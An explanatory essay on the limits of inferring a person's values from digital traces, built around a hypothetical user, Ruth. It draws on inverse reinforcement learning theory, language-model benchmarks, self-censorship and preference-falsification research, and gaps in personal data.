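1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π. So no pair that fits Ruth's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
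2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs need only a few lines beyond a program for π. The indifferent one amounts to "ignore the reward and do π". All three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Turning any pair into its opposite takes two minus signs. Simplicity can hardly distinguish a Ruth who wants R from one who wants −R.
4. The human pair is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each of Ruth's biases is. People will bid more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, for instance, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of one real person would need many such figures.

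The fourth step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. The other steps hold for any reasonable programming language, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". If the conjecture is right, an observer who prefers simpler explanations would favour the absurd versions of Ruth over the human one.

All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, likewise notes that if two scientific theories always agree, anyone can use either. An agent, however, has to act on the reward function. If it believes the rational reading, it will help Ruth get more work done, and if it believes the anti-rational one, it will keep her away from her desk. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the agent does, some reward function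 that fits Ruth's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### What added assumptions can do

Choosing among the values that fit Ruth's record requires assuming something about her that her behaviour cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals a person is likely to have. People make them constantly. For example, when Ruth sighs as she turns down an invitation, her sister doesn't consider whether Ruth wants to be miserable but is bad at achieving it. People also tend to agree about when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

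Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help an observer infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and he has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair, and be letting him win to flatter him. Staying in could therefore serve either of two opposite goals. An observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided he understood what each step referred to.

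*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more practical source of assumptions: watching people on tasks where the researcher already knows the goal. Their mistakes show how they turn goals into actions, which helps the researcher interpret their behaviour where the goal is unknown. This assumes that people plan in much the same way in both settings. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses a related problem, estimating what a person tends to overlook. It accepts that this is possible in principle with enough data and an accurate model of how people decide, but such models are scarce. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology, and the simplified accounts researchers use instead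 may produce systematic errors.

An agent could also step in and see how the user reacts. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) first prove that watching is sometimes useless. Suppose 80% of Ruth's family weekends and 60% of her working weekends go well, but she registers only half of the good ones as good. She then counts 40% of her family weekends and 30% of her working weekends as good. A second person judges every weekend correctly, but only 40% of their family weekends and 30% of their working weekends go well. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, every sequence of choices is equally likely from either of them. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether family weekends usually go well but are often misjudged, or go well less often and are judged correctly.

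The proposed remedy works for confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives it up, while a biased one carries on. The test would not work for Ruth's forgetfulness, since she and her double both recognise a bad weekend. She would also probably resent an agent ruining a series of weekends to study her. Asking her would be kinder, though the question may influence her answer.

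### Which reading do language models choose?

A language model that reads Ruth's email has its own assumptions, learned from human writing. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for these assumptions. Its opening example is a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she values explanations or that she likes family doctors, and her choices would distinguish the two only if she had to choose between a specialist who explains the treatment and a family doctor who doesn't.

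Ruth's record is ambiguous in the same way. Both times she refused an invitation, it came from Dana and she had pressing work. "Ruth avoids Dana" and "Ruth puts work first" explain this equally well. Her response to an invitation from Dana for a free weekend would distinguish them.

In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices made by an invented user, each between two AI products. The user might always choose a product that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swaps the styles, so the model has to predict whether this user would choose the informal product that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the style, and random guessing would score 0.5.

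The nine models averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers, and all scored below 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 0.40, and GPT-4.1 mini lowest, at 0.23. Forty examples helped no more than five, presumably because every example contained the same coincidence. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, since their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

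The benchmark measures which reading a model prefers when the examples support both equally. The data therefore contain no correct answer, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. Volunteers expected the value to determine the user's choice in 91% of trials, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, which made their task much easier.

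Even when the models were explicitly told to follow the value behind a series of choices, they scored below chance. They did well in a separate check that named the values for them, so they seem to have had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the agents on sale in late 2026 run on much newer models that may do better.

### Inferring motives from screenshots

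*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawn, a system that attempts this step, and presents it as a response to the inversion problem. Dawn takes screenshots as someone uses a computer, and a language model writes down what the person did. A second model looks for groups of observations that form a pattern or conflict with one another, and proposes a motive for each group. For example, a user might switch between three note-taking apps, spend an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandon a half-written outline. Together, these actions suggest that the user enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

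One observation can support several motives, so the links form a lattice instead of a tree, which gives the method its name. Dawn then repeats the process on the motives to find those that recur from day to day.

Nine people let Dawn record their screens for at least four days. They then rated 174 statements about themselves, half from Dawn and half from an existing system that stays closer to the facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, Dawn's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person is, against −0.37 for the other system's. Dawn's statements scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but nine people are too few to rule out that Dawn is less accurate.

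Twelve other people rated actions that an agent proposed to take for them, such as ways to help with a research paper. When the agent could draw on Dawn's inferred motives, its proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 when it knew only the details of the task. Both kinds of proposal scored 4.87 for short-term usefulness.

Relying on users' opinions is also the study's main weakness. One woman thought that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of Dawn's conclusions about her. She may be right, but as Yun and colleagues warned, people can agree with a persuasive explanation even when it is inaccurate. The errors are easier to interpret. Dawn told one man that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and implied that the cooking was a problem. He agreed about the tension but not that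 the cooking was a problem. His record showed both activities, but the idea that research should come first came from the model. Another participant found that several statements described who she was during spring break, the only period Dawn had data on.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore applies to Dawn too. Dawn depends on normative assumptions, which it takes from a language model. But it states its conclusions in plain words, which gave the man who liked cooking a chance to disagree.

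### How far psychology narrows the choice

Ordinary knowledge of people rules out nearly all the readings that Armstrong and Mindermann allow. An agent can safely assume that Ruth has preferences of some kind and is not pursuing misery. The remaining readings are all normal human ones. Ruth may love her work, she may dread disappointing her boss, or she may have been using work as an excuse to avoid Dana since the quarrel about their aunt. Each would explain both refusals but make a different reply to the new invitation sensible.

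Psychologists have done the most to separate such readings where a distortion is common and measured, and the same kind of choice recurs. Search results meet all three conditions, but Ruth's invitation meets none. In her case, what psychologists know about people in general can only make some readings more likely than others.

The assumptions also vary more than people within one culture might realise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An agent whose model was trained mainly on one culture's writing will tend to explain Ruth's behaviour as people in that culture would.

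So psychology can plausibly narrow the readings of a decision like Ruth's from an unlimited number to three or four. Choosing among those depends largely on what she was thinking when she wrote the two refusals, and she put very little of that in her emails.

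## What do people think or say that never enters the record?

Ruth took four days to write her second refusal, a three-sentence email to Dana. In that time she might have typed a longer reply and deleted it, considered driving up for just the Saturday, and talked it over with her sister. Her agent can read only the email. Researchers have measured some of what goes unrecorded, including words people type but decide not to post.

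### Typed but not posted

*Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) followed 3.9 million English-speaking Facebook users in the United States and Britain for 17 days in July 2012. Facebook's website registered when someone typed at least five characters into the box for a new post or a comment. If the person had not posted within ten minutes, Das and Kramer counted the text as censored. The text stayed in the user's browser, and Facebook received only a signal that the user had typed something.

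Over 17 days, 71% of users withheld something at least once. People abandoned 33% of the posts and 13% of the comments they started, and the rate depended on where they were writing.

| What the user had started to write | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Post to a group | 38% |
| Status update | 34% |
| Post on a friend's timeline | 25% |
| Post on an event page | 25% |
| Comment on a photo | 15% |
| Comment on a group post | 14% |
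| Comment on a status update | 12% |
| Comment on a timeline post | 11% |

These rates are probably too high, as Das and Kramer acknowledge. Someone who typed a few words and went to answer the door counts as a self-censor, and so does someone who posted the same words twelve minutes later. But the method also misses anything people decided against saying before they started typing.

Men withheld 26% more posts than women, and the gap was wider among users with mostly male friends, but there was no such difference for comments. Older users withheld fewer posts than younger ones but more comments. People whose friends fell into many separate circles held back more, while people with politically varied friends held back less. Users who sorted their friends into lists and groups held back more, perhaps because fewer remarks seem relevant to a narrow group. Das and Kramer had expected these users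 to hold back less, since they could choose who saw a post.

Das and Kramer could not see what people withheld, but they describe a small diary study that gives some idea of why. Eighteen Facebook users noted things they had thought of posting and hadn't. They held back to avoid starting an argument, offending somebody, boring people or seeming unlike themselves, or because posting was too much trouble at that moment. All but the last of these reasons concern readers. An agent that learns about Ruth from her posts therefore learns mainly from opinions she thought her relatives and her colleagues would both tolerate.

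Recovering the missing text would not always help. In *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022) collected tweets from more than 200,000 users in August 2015. About 11% of the tweets later disappeared, some because Twitter removed them. Annotators checked 100 deleted tweets and 100 that had stayed up for anything the author might regret. They found it in 16 of the deleted tweets and 6 of the others. The annotators, who were strangers to the users, could not tell from the text why people had deleted the other 84.

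### Messages people never send

People also leave private messages unsent for similar reasons. Yin and Xiao (2026) interviewed 20 people, most of them young women, about messages they had written to someone but never sent (*The Words That Can't Be Shared*). The intended recipients were mainly partners, relatives and friends. Most participants had meant to send the message when they started writing it.

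Some people held back what they wanted to say after imagining the reply. One woman wanted an apology but feared the man would ask why she cared so much. Another kept quiet about what bothered her in a close friendship to avoid awkwardness, and eventually lost the friendship anyway. A third thought an angry message would spoil her image as a level-headed therapist.

One participant felt guilty about not talking to their grandparents and worried that the grandparents would die before hearing the reason. An agent that searched this person's messages would find no contact with the grandparents and could easily conclude that they didn't matter to the participant.

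Some unsent messages are stored where an agent could read them. Twelve of the 20 participants wrote theirs in a separate app, nearly always a notes app or a similar one such as Google Docs, because it felt more private and they couldn't press "send" by accident. An agent with access to those notes would find people's angriest and most affectionate thoughts, and might mistake them for the true feelings that their polite emails hide.

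It would often be a mistake to treat an unsent message as the writer's settled view. One woman in the study writes out everything her husband has done to annoy her, as if she were going to send it, and rereads it later. Writing it reminds her of his compassion and why she is with him. Another wrote a furious letter to a former boyfriend after deciding that he didn't care about her. She later thought that he would have cried if he had read it.

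Yin and Xiao also gave eight of the participants nine altered versions of a notes app to try. People wrote more frankly when the app had an option to burn the message or a promise never to send it. They wrote more carefully when they knew the app would read their words back to them. One participant felt that both kinds of writing were authentic. People may also write more carefully in their notes if they know that an agent reads them.

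If Ruth wrote Dana an angry message but didn't send it, both her anger and her decision not to send it would be evidence about her. She might have held back out of loyalty or fear of another quarrel, and the draft alone wouldn't show which.

### What a final answer leaves out

Even a sent message shows what a person decided but very little of how they reached the decision. Suppose that when Dana's second invitation came, Ruth's reasons for declining added up to 9 on some private scale. Whether her reasons for accepting added up to 8 or to 1, she would decline, and she could send the same email.

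The difference matters now that her calendar is empty. If work made up 4 of the 9 points, 5 remain. Ruth would accept the new invitation in the first case, where 5 is less than 8, and decline again in the second, where 5 is more than 1.

Her email also leaves out the other options she considered. Dana had offered a weekend, and Ruth turned it down. She may have thought of coming just for lunch on the Saturday and decided that it would look half-hearted, or of asking Dana to stay with her in the spring and never got round to it. If the agent writes in its profile that Ruth chose work over family, it has assumed that those were the only two options.

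An agent can learn more about a person's reasons when that person faces the same choice many times. If Ruth accepted about half of Dana's invitations under similar conditions, the agent could infer that her reasons for accepting and declining were nearly balanced. It could infer little from two refusals, because a person who is equally likely to accept or decline will decline twice in a row a quarter of the time.

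People's reasons against the choices they make are especially likely to go unrecorded. If Ruth accepts an invitation, she will probably write that she is looking forward to it. She won't mention her knee, or that she nearly said no. An agent that learns from a series of these replies will overestimate how keen she is.

### Preferences people only pretend to have

Besides leaving things out, Ruth might say something untrue. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls it preference falsification when someone publicly states a preference they do not privately hold. A private preference here is the position someone would take in a secret ballot.

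In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he was in exile. Kuran, an economist, argues that revolutions surprise almost everyone because people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak.

His model places opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with private preference x chooses a public position y to get the most from two things added together:

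V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the benefit to the person's reputation from being known to hold y. N is the benefit of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x.

Suppose Dana asks the family's group chat whether to hold the hill weekend every year. Twelve relatives will answer, so no single reply is likely to decide it. Kuran assumes the same about individuals in politics. A relative gains 0.7 in reputation by saying yes (y = 1) and 0.1 by saying no (y = 0). For simplicity, let the benefit of honesty equal 1 − |x − y|.

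| Private preference (0 = against, 1 = in favour) | Total from saying yes | Total from saying no | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

A relative who would vote against a family plan in a secret ballot can give the same answer in the group chat as one who is enthusiastic about it.

In Kuran's model, a position also becomes more rewarding as more people take it publicly. Suppose a few relatives complain about the cost, so that yes and no are now worth 0.4 each to a person's reputation. The relative at 0.3 then gets 0.7 from saying yes and 1.1 from saying no, and switches to no. An agent reading the chat would probably record a change of mind, although this relative was against the plan all along.

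Longer documents can contain false statements too. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. Of these students, 88% said they had at least once pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically, though this doesn't show how often they pretended. More than 80% also said they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views, and an agent with access to a student's documents might treat that work as good evidence of what the student believes.

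Kuran's model fits Ruth's reply to her own invitation less well than it fits the group chat. Her answer decides how she spends the weekend, so if she said yes without wanting to go, she would lose two days. A false reason for saying no is much easier to give. Dana can hardly resent work as an excuse, and Ruth could have used it whether or not it was what kept her away.

The private preference is also not always the right one for an agent to act on. Perhaps Ruth would rather stay at home but wants to go because Dana would be hurt if she didn't. A secret ballot would let Ruth answer without considering Dana's feelings, which may be what matters most to her. If her agent somehow detected her private preference and declined for her, it would have misjudged her values.

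### When X hid people's likes

If people hide what they like to protect their reputation, they should show more of it when fewer people can see. X, formerly Twitter, provided a test on 12 June 2024, when it stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The posts had received 324 million likes.

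The researchers classed accounts as risky to be seen liking if they belonged to politicians, political influencers, sex workers on the subscription site OnlyFans, or people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, lists as extremists. They compared these accounts with those of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. If likes rose by 5% for both groups after likers were hidden, the researchers would conclude that the change had no particular effect on the risky accounts.

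They found an extra rise of about 1% for the risky accounts (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%). Likes on those accounts fell by about 1% relative to reposts, which remained public (95% confidence interval −2.5% to 0.5%). Neither result differs reliably from zero, and the results were similar in a period four months after the change.

Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American users to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics. For posts about abortion, the average was 35.5 if others could see the like and 40.3 if they couldn't. Across six contentious topics, average ratings were 3 to 5 points higher when likes were private. Ratings for art and for charities that fight hunger barely changed, though those for pop culture rose by nearly 4. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people don't always do what they say they would, which may be why the small rise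 in the survey didn't appear on X.

This is evidence against the idea that many people would endorse risky posts if they could do so privately. An agent should therefore be slow to assume that Ruth's silence on a subject hides a strong opinion.

But it is weaker evidence against self-censorship in general. Users can still see who liked their own posts, so the change made likes only partly private. Some users already had a second account for things they wanted to hide. Heavy users and automated accounts produce a large share of all likes, which could hide a change among ordinary users.

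The study also counts total likes and does not follow individuals. Kuran's theory predicts false endorsements as well as hidden ones. Someone who used to like a politician's posts to please their friends has less reason to do so once the friends can't see. If some people stopped liking posts for that reason while others started, the total might stay the same.

A like takes a second and doesn't commit anyone to anything. People who freely like a politician's posts may still be very careful about what they write to a cousin.

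### Different values with different people

Ruth holds back different things from different people. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use the term "demonstrated values" for the values a person expresses within a particular relationship. They built a system, also called Value Faces, that estimates these values from old chats.

In Value Faces, users upload their chat histories from services such as WhatsApp, Discord, Slack and iMessage, with a separate history for each person or group. A gap of more than two hours starts a new conversation. For each conversation, a language model rates the user on the ten Schwartz values, from 1 for expressing the opposite of a value to 5 for expressing it strongly.

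The model can also return "no data". In early trials without that option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. An agent could make the same mistake and conclude that Ruth doesn't care about tradition because she and Dana have never discussed it by email.

The system then averages the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight) × confidence

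Insight is the model's estimate, here from 0 to 1, of how much the conversation reveals about the user's values in general. Confidence is how clearly the conversation shows the value in question. Say Ruth comforts Dana after a bad week, and the model rates her benevolence 5, with an insight of 1 and a confidence of 0.8, for a weight of 0.8. In another conversation, they only arrange a time to meet, and the model rates her benevolence 2, with an insight of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, for a weight of 0.1. The weighted average of her benevolence towards Dana is 4.7, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

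Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, contributed 79 chat logs. In the first test, Value Faces built a profile of each relationship from 70% of its conversations, then used only the value ratings to match other conversations to a relationship. The matches were correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people.

So the values people express seem to vary with who they are talking to, but the system still got most conversations wrong. Some of its success may also reflect what people were talking about. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed the score to the subject of the chat. The model also used the other person's messages as context, so that person's values may have affected the ratings.

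The second test measured whether people recognised the differences. Before seeing any results, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". When they gave a non-neutral answer, they agreed with the system about which relationship showed more of the value in 71.2% of cases. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Koo and colleagues had picked the largest differences the system found for each person, so agreement on a typical difference would probably be lower.

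Participants could often explain why their scores differed across contexts. One man scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, and he thought this was because he had to direct people. A woman was surprised by her high score for self-direction with her boss until she reread the chats and noticed how much freedom her boss gave her.

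### Calls, meetings and private jokes

The participants also knew what was missing from their chats. One man used Discord mostly for voice calls, which Value Faces couldn't analyse. Another texted his friends but phoned his father about anything substantial. A third said the profile was accurate for what it covered, but added, "I call people or meet in person for important conversations".

These gaps are systematic, since the calls and meetings tend to cover the most serious subjects. Koo and colleagues may have added to the problem by letting people choose which chats to upload. Several people in the early trials admitted to holding back chats they considered too sensitive, even after learning that the researchers would not keep the text.

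Some of what reached the system made little sense without pictures or shared history. In one chat, the model found threatening and religious language. The participant explained that it came from silly photographs and a running joke about *The Exorcist*, a horror film. The model gave another man a low rating for universalism with his mother because it took a joke seriously. Ruth's agent will probably misread a few of her family's jokes too.

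One participant noticed that achievement hardly showed in his chats and said, "I value Achievement way more than I expressed in conversations." People don't necessarily talk most about what they care about most, whatever the medium. Somebody who works hard every day may see no reason to mention it to friends.

### Is what people express a measure of what they value?

Koo and colleagues argue that systems should not automatically treat what a person expresses as a "noisy proxy" for an underlying trait. On their view, how Ruth comes across to Dana is worth knowing in itself, and no relationship shows the real Ruth more than another.

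Taken literally, the noisy-proxy view amounts to this:

expression = value + random error

Two results count modestly against this being the full explanation. Value Faces matched conversations to relationships better than chance, and participants recognised the differences between relationships in advance. If the explanation were complete, those differences would be accidental and neither result would have occurred.

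They fit another version just as well:

expression = value + effect of the relationship + random error

In this version, Ruth has a general level of benevolence, and being with Dana raises or lowers how much of it she shows. What she shows still measures the value, but with a bias, like a bathroom scale when people always weigh themselves in their clothes. Two participants seemed to think this way. One man found that his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire results, and a woman thought the values that stayed the same everywhere described her. Neither of the study's two main tests can distinguish this version from Koo and colleagues' own view.

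The distinction matters less for some tasks. An agent writing to Dana as Ruth should go by how Ruth writes to Dana, because averaging in her messages to her boss would make the email stiffer. The chatbot persona that Yun and colleagues' participants recognised as themselves may have had a similar limitation, since it was built from conversations with a single, unusual listener.

Deciding whether Ruth should go is harder. The choice involves her family and her work, and she may express quite different values in each. The agent needs to know how much each value matters to her across both, and it has to use her messages as evidence, however biased they are.

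If the man who seldom mentioned achievement had to choose between a weekend with friends and finishing a job application, his agent, relying on his chats, would wrongly favour the weekend with friends.

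## What do traces leave out about a person's past and circumstances?

Ruth's agent lacks a lot of information about her that she never decided to withhold, such as her old quarrel with Dana. Dana nursed their aunt through a long illness, while Ruth, who lived three hours away, visited once a month and told Dana she was doing it badly. They argued in a kitchen and over a landline, so none of Ruth's online accounts contain a record of it.

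Other gaps are more recent. Ruth drives a neighbour to hospital every Thursday, which they arranged over the garden fence. She pays cash at the market. When she left her last job, her employer closed her work account, and she lost nine years of email.

### Missing people, missing activities and misread records

Survey researchers have a standard scheme for sorting the errors in their estimates, which *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts to digital traces. The adapted scheme separates errors of representation, which concern who is in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern how well the traces measure what a researcher wants to know. The paper's running example is estimating approval of a president from tweets. The middle column below follows that example, and the last column applies the scheme to Ruth.

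| Problem | Approval of a president, from tweets | Ruth's values, from her accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Many voters don't use Twitter | The agent's general ideas about families come from people unlike Ruth |
| Missing activities | A search for "Trump" misses tweets about "the president" | A search for "Dana" misses an email about "your cousin" |
| Misread records | A kind tweet about the president's private life counts as approval of his work | An order by Ruth's daughter counts as Ruth's |

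Sen and colleagues wrote for people who study whole populations. For an agent with one user, people missing from the data matter only indirectly, through the model's general assumptions about people. Missing activities and misread records affect the agent directly, and misread records are easier to correct. A researcher can filter out tweets about playing a trump card after collecting them, but must collect again to get the tweets that the search missed.

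Sen and colleagues point out that someone who uses a platform but leaves no relevant trace there looks the same as someone who doesn't use it. Ruth's agent has a similar problem when it finds nothing about volunteering. She may not volunteer, she may volunteer without creating a record, or the record may be in an app she never connected.

The design of a service also affects what people record on it. Facebook suggests friends, so some friendships on the site partly reflect its suggestions. Ruth's calendar has a simpler bias, because she uses it for things she would otherwise forget. It includes the dentist but not the Thursday drives, which she never forgets. An agent that judged her commitments by her calendar would miss those drives, even though they are her firmest commitment.

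### Who leaves few traces?

In the United States, only 7 million adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in 2020, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had estimated 25.9 million for 2010, but later cut that figure to 13.5 million. The CFPB (2025) explains that its original data left out some kinds of record, so people whose only entries were deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts seemed to have no record. Similarly, an agent connected to two of a user's five accounts can wrongly conclude that a record doesn't exist when it is in one of the other three.

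Digital traces often leave out what a person did. American consumers make about one in seven payments in cash, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice reveals stable consumer preferences* (2026). A bank statement shows the withdrawal but not whether the money went to a church collection or a card game.

The gap is wider for some people than for others. Consumers aged 55 and over make an average of ten cash payments a month, compared with two for those aged 18 to 24. The differences by place and income are smaller. Federal Reserve Financial Services reports nine a month for rural residents and six for everyone else, and seven for households earning under $25,000 and five for those earning over $150,000. An agent will therefore tend to have a thinner record of an older user's spending, though these averages don't show whether the missing purchases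 would reveal much about anyone's values.

### How much does silence tell an agent?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 volunteer, and half of those volunteers leave a digital trace of it, such as a sign-up email. Nobody else leaves such a trace, so 800 people have none, including 200 who volunteer. An agent that assumes none of the 800 volunteer would be wrong about one in four of them.

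The silence is still evidence. Before looking, the agent should have put the chance that a given person volunteers at 40%, and finding nothing lowers it to 25%. How far it should fall depends on how often volunteering leaves a trace. If v is the share of people who volunteer and t is the share of volunteers who leave a trace, then among people without one the share who volunteer is

v(1 − t) / (1 − vt)

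| Volunteers who leave a trace (t) | Share of silent people who volunteer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 95% | 3% |

If nearly every volunteer signs up through an app, an agent can safely infer that someone with no sign-up record doesn't volunteer, but the missing record is no evidence of this if no volunteers use an app.

An average value of t can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose the 1,000 people are 500 younger and 500 older adults, with 200 volunteers in each group. If 160 of the younger volunteers leave a trace but only 40 of the older ones do, the totals are the same as before. Among people without a trace, 40 of the 340 younger adults volunteer (12%), compared with 160 of the 460 older adults (35%). An agent that assumed people without a trace don't volunteer would be wrong nearly three times as often about the older adults.

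These figures only cover whether people volunteer, and someone who doesn't may still care about others. Some of the 600 who don't volunteer would like to but work nights or look after a parent. So an agent that sees no mention of volunteering and infers that the person doesn't care about others will be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### The circumstances of a choice

A record can also list every choice accurately yet omit the conditions under which the person chose. Ruth bought 46 train tickets last year, 41 of them at the cheapest fare. Forty of the trips were for work, and her employer refunds only the cheapest fare. On the six trips she paid for herself, she bought a better seat five times. An agent that saw only her ticket purchases could wrongly conclude that she would rather save money than sit comfortably, because the refund rule is in a staff handbook on her employer's system.

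A tight budget has a similar effect. Two of Ruth's friends give to the same food bank. One gives $10 a month out of the $40 she has left after rent and bills, and the other gives $50 out of $2,000. The second friend looks five times as generous from the receipts, even though the first gives ten times as large a share of what she can spare.

An agent could try to estimate what someone can afford by predicting their income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) tested such predictions on 2,623 Americans who shared their Facebook data and reported their income. Predictions from Likes and status updates correlated with income at 0.43, about the same as predictions from age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and zip code together (0.42), but left more than 80% of the variation in income unexplained. Payslips would show what Ruth's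 friend earns, but not that the friend sends cash to a brother every month.

People also buy things for others. Kindelan (2018) notes in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* that buying a present for a friend's new baby can bring on advertisements for baby products. If Ruth orders a walking frame for her neighbour, an agent that assumes it is for Ruth will infer that she can't manage Dana's hill walk. It will also miss the evidence that she looks after her neighbour. Purchases like this may be better evidence of a person's values than anything they buy for themselves, provided the agent knows who they were for.

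Sen and colleagues note that one account can stand for a group of people. This makes it harder to learn about any one of them. If Ruth and her daughter share an account at a shop, an agent may build a profile of somebody who likes both gardening and heavy metal, which describes neither of them. A delivery name or a shoe size sometimes identifies the buyer, but often nothing does.

### Gillian Brockell's letter

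Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. When she went back to social media after the stillbirth, it was still full of advertisements for baby products. In December she published an open letter to technology companies, arguing that if they could work out that she was pregnant, they could also work out that her baby had died.

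Her letter and the press reports make it possible to check who knew what.

| Signal | Company that had it |
|---|---|
| The hashtags #30weekspregnant and #babybump | Instagram, owned by Facebook |
| Clicks on advertisements for maternity wear | Facebook |
| A baby registry | Amazon |
| Searches for crib paint, and later for "baby not moving" | Google |
| Three days without posting | Each social network, for its own site |
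| The announcement of the stillbirth | Twitter |

The Independent's *Woman writes open letter to tech companies about advertising* covers the registry and the paint, and *Woman slams social media firms for baby ads after stillbirth* says the announcement was on Twitter. According to Tommy's' *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, Brockell also suspected, but did not know, that Amazon had passed her due date to Facebook.

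Most of the later signals were ambiguous. Many women who search for "baby not moving" go on to have healthy babies, and three days of silence would fit an early birth just as well. The announcement was clear. Kindelan reports that Brockell's letter described a post containing the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", with about 200 teardrop emoticons from friends. Twitter, at least, therefore had the information. Whether Facebook did too depends on whether she also posted the news there.

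Brockell had also tried to correct the companies. She marked the advertisements as not relevant to her, and then got advertisements aimed at new mothers. "It seemed what it learned was that I had delivered," she told BuzzFeed News, in *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*. No company confirmed this, and shops advertise pushchairs and nursing bras to pregnant women too, so the new advertisements may not have been a response to her feedback. But her explanation is plausible, because most women who lose interest in maternity wear at that stage have had a baby, and the button gave her no way to say that hers was stillborn.

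Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised and pointed Brockell to a setting that hides advertisements about parenting. CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* reports that he conceded the setting "still needs improvement". Brockell found it needlessly hard to reach, and after she changed it, she saw an advertisement about adoption. Anna England-Kerr, whose daughter was stillborn the same year, used the same setting, but it failed. Facebook blamed a bug connected with its machine-learning models, according to BGR.

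The companies could detect a pregnancy, which is worth money to advertisers, but apparently could not detect that one had ended badly. A current language model could almost certainly detect this from Brockell's announcement, but it would need access to the post, and someone would have to have built the system to change what she saw in response.

### Can a life story fill the gap?

If the past left no traces, an agent could ask the user to describe it. Psychologists have collected life stories for decades, partly because people tend to organise them around what they value. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could recover those values. The participants, psychology students in New Zealand, also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The software counted how often each student used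 words from a list of 1,068 that were sorted by Schwartz value.

In the first study, 106 students described one positive experience and one great challenge. The word counts correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.07, averaged over the ten values. In the second, 152 students described the seven memories most central to their lives, in about 2,000 words, and the average correlation was 0.12. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, word counts with that correlation would rank two random students correctly 54% of the time. A third group made up stories about pictures, and the average correlation was 0.01.

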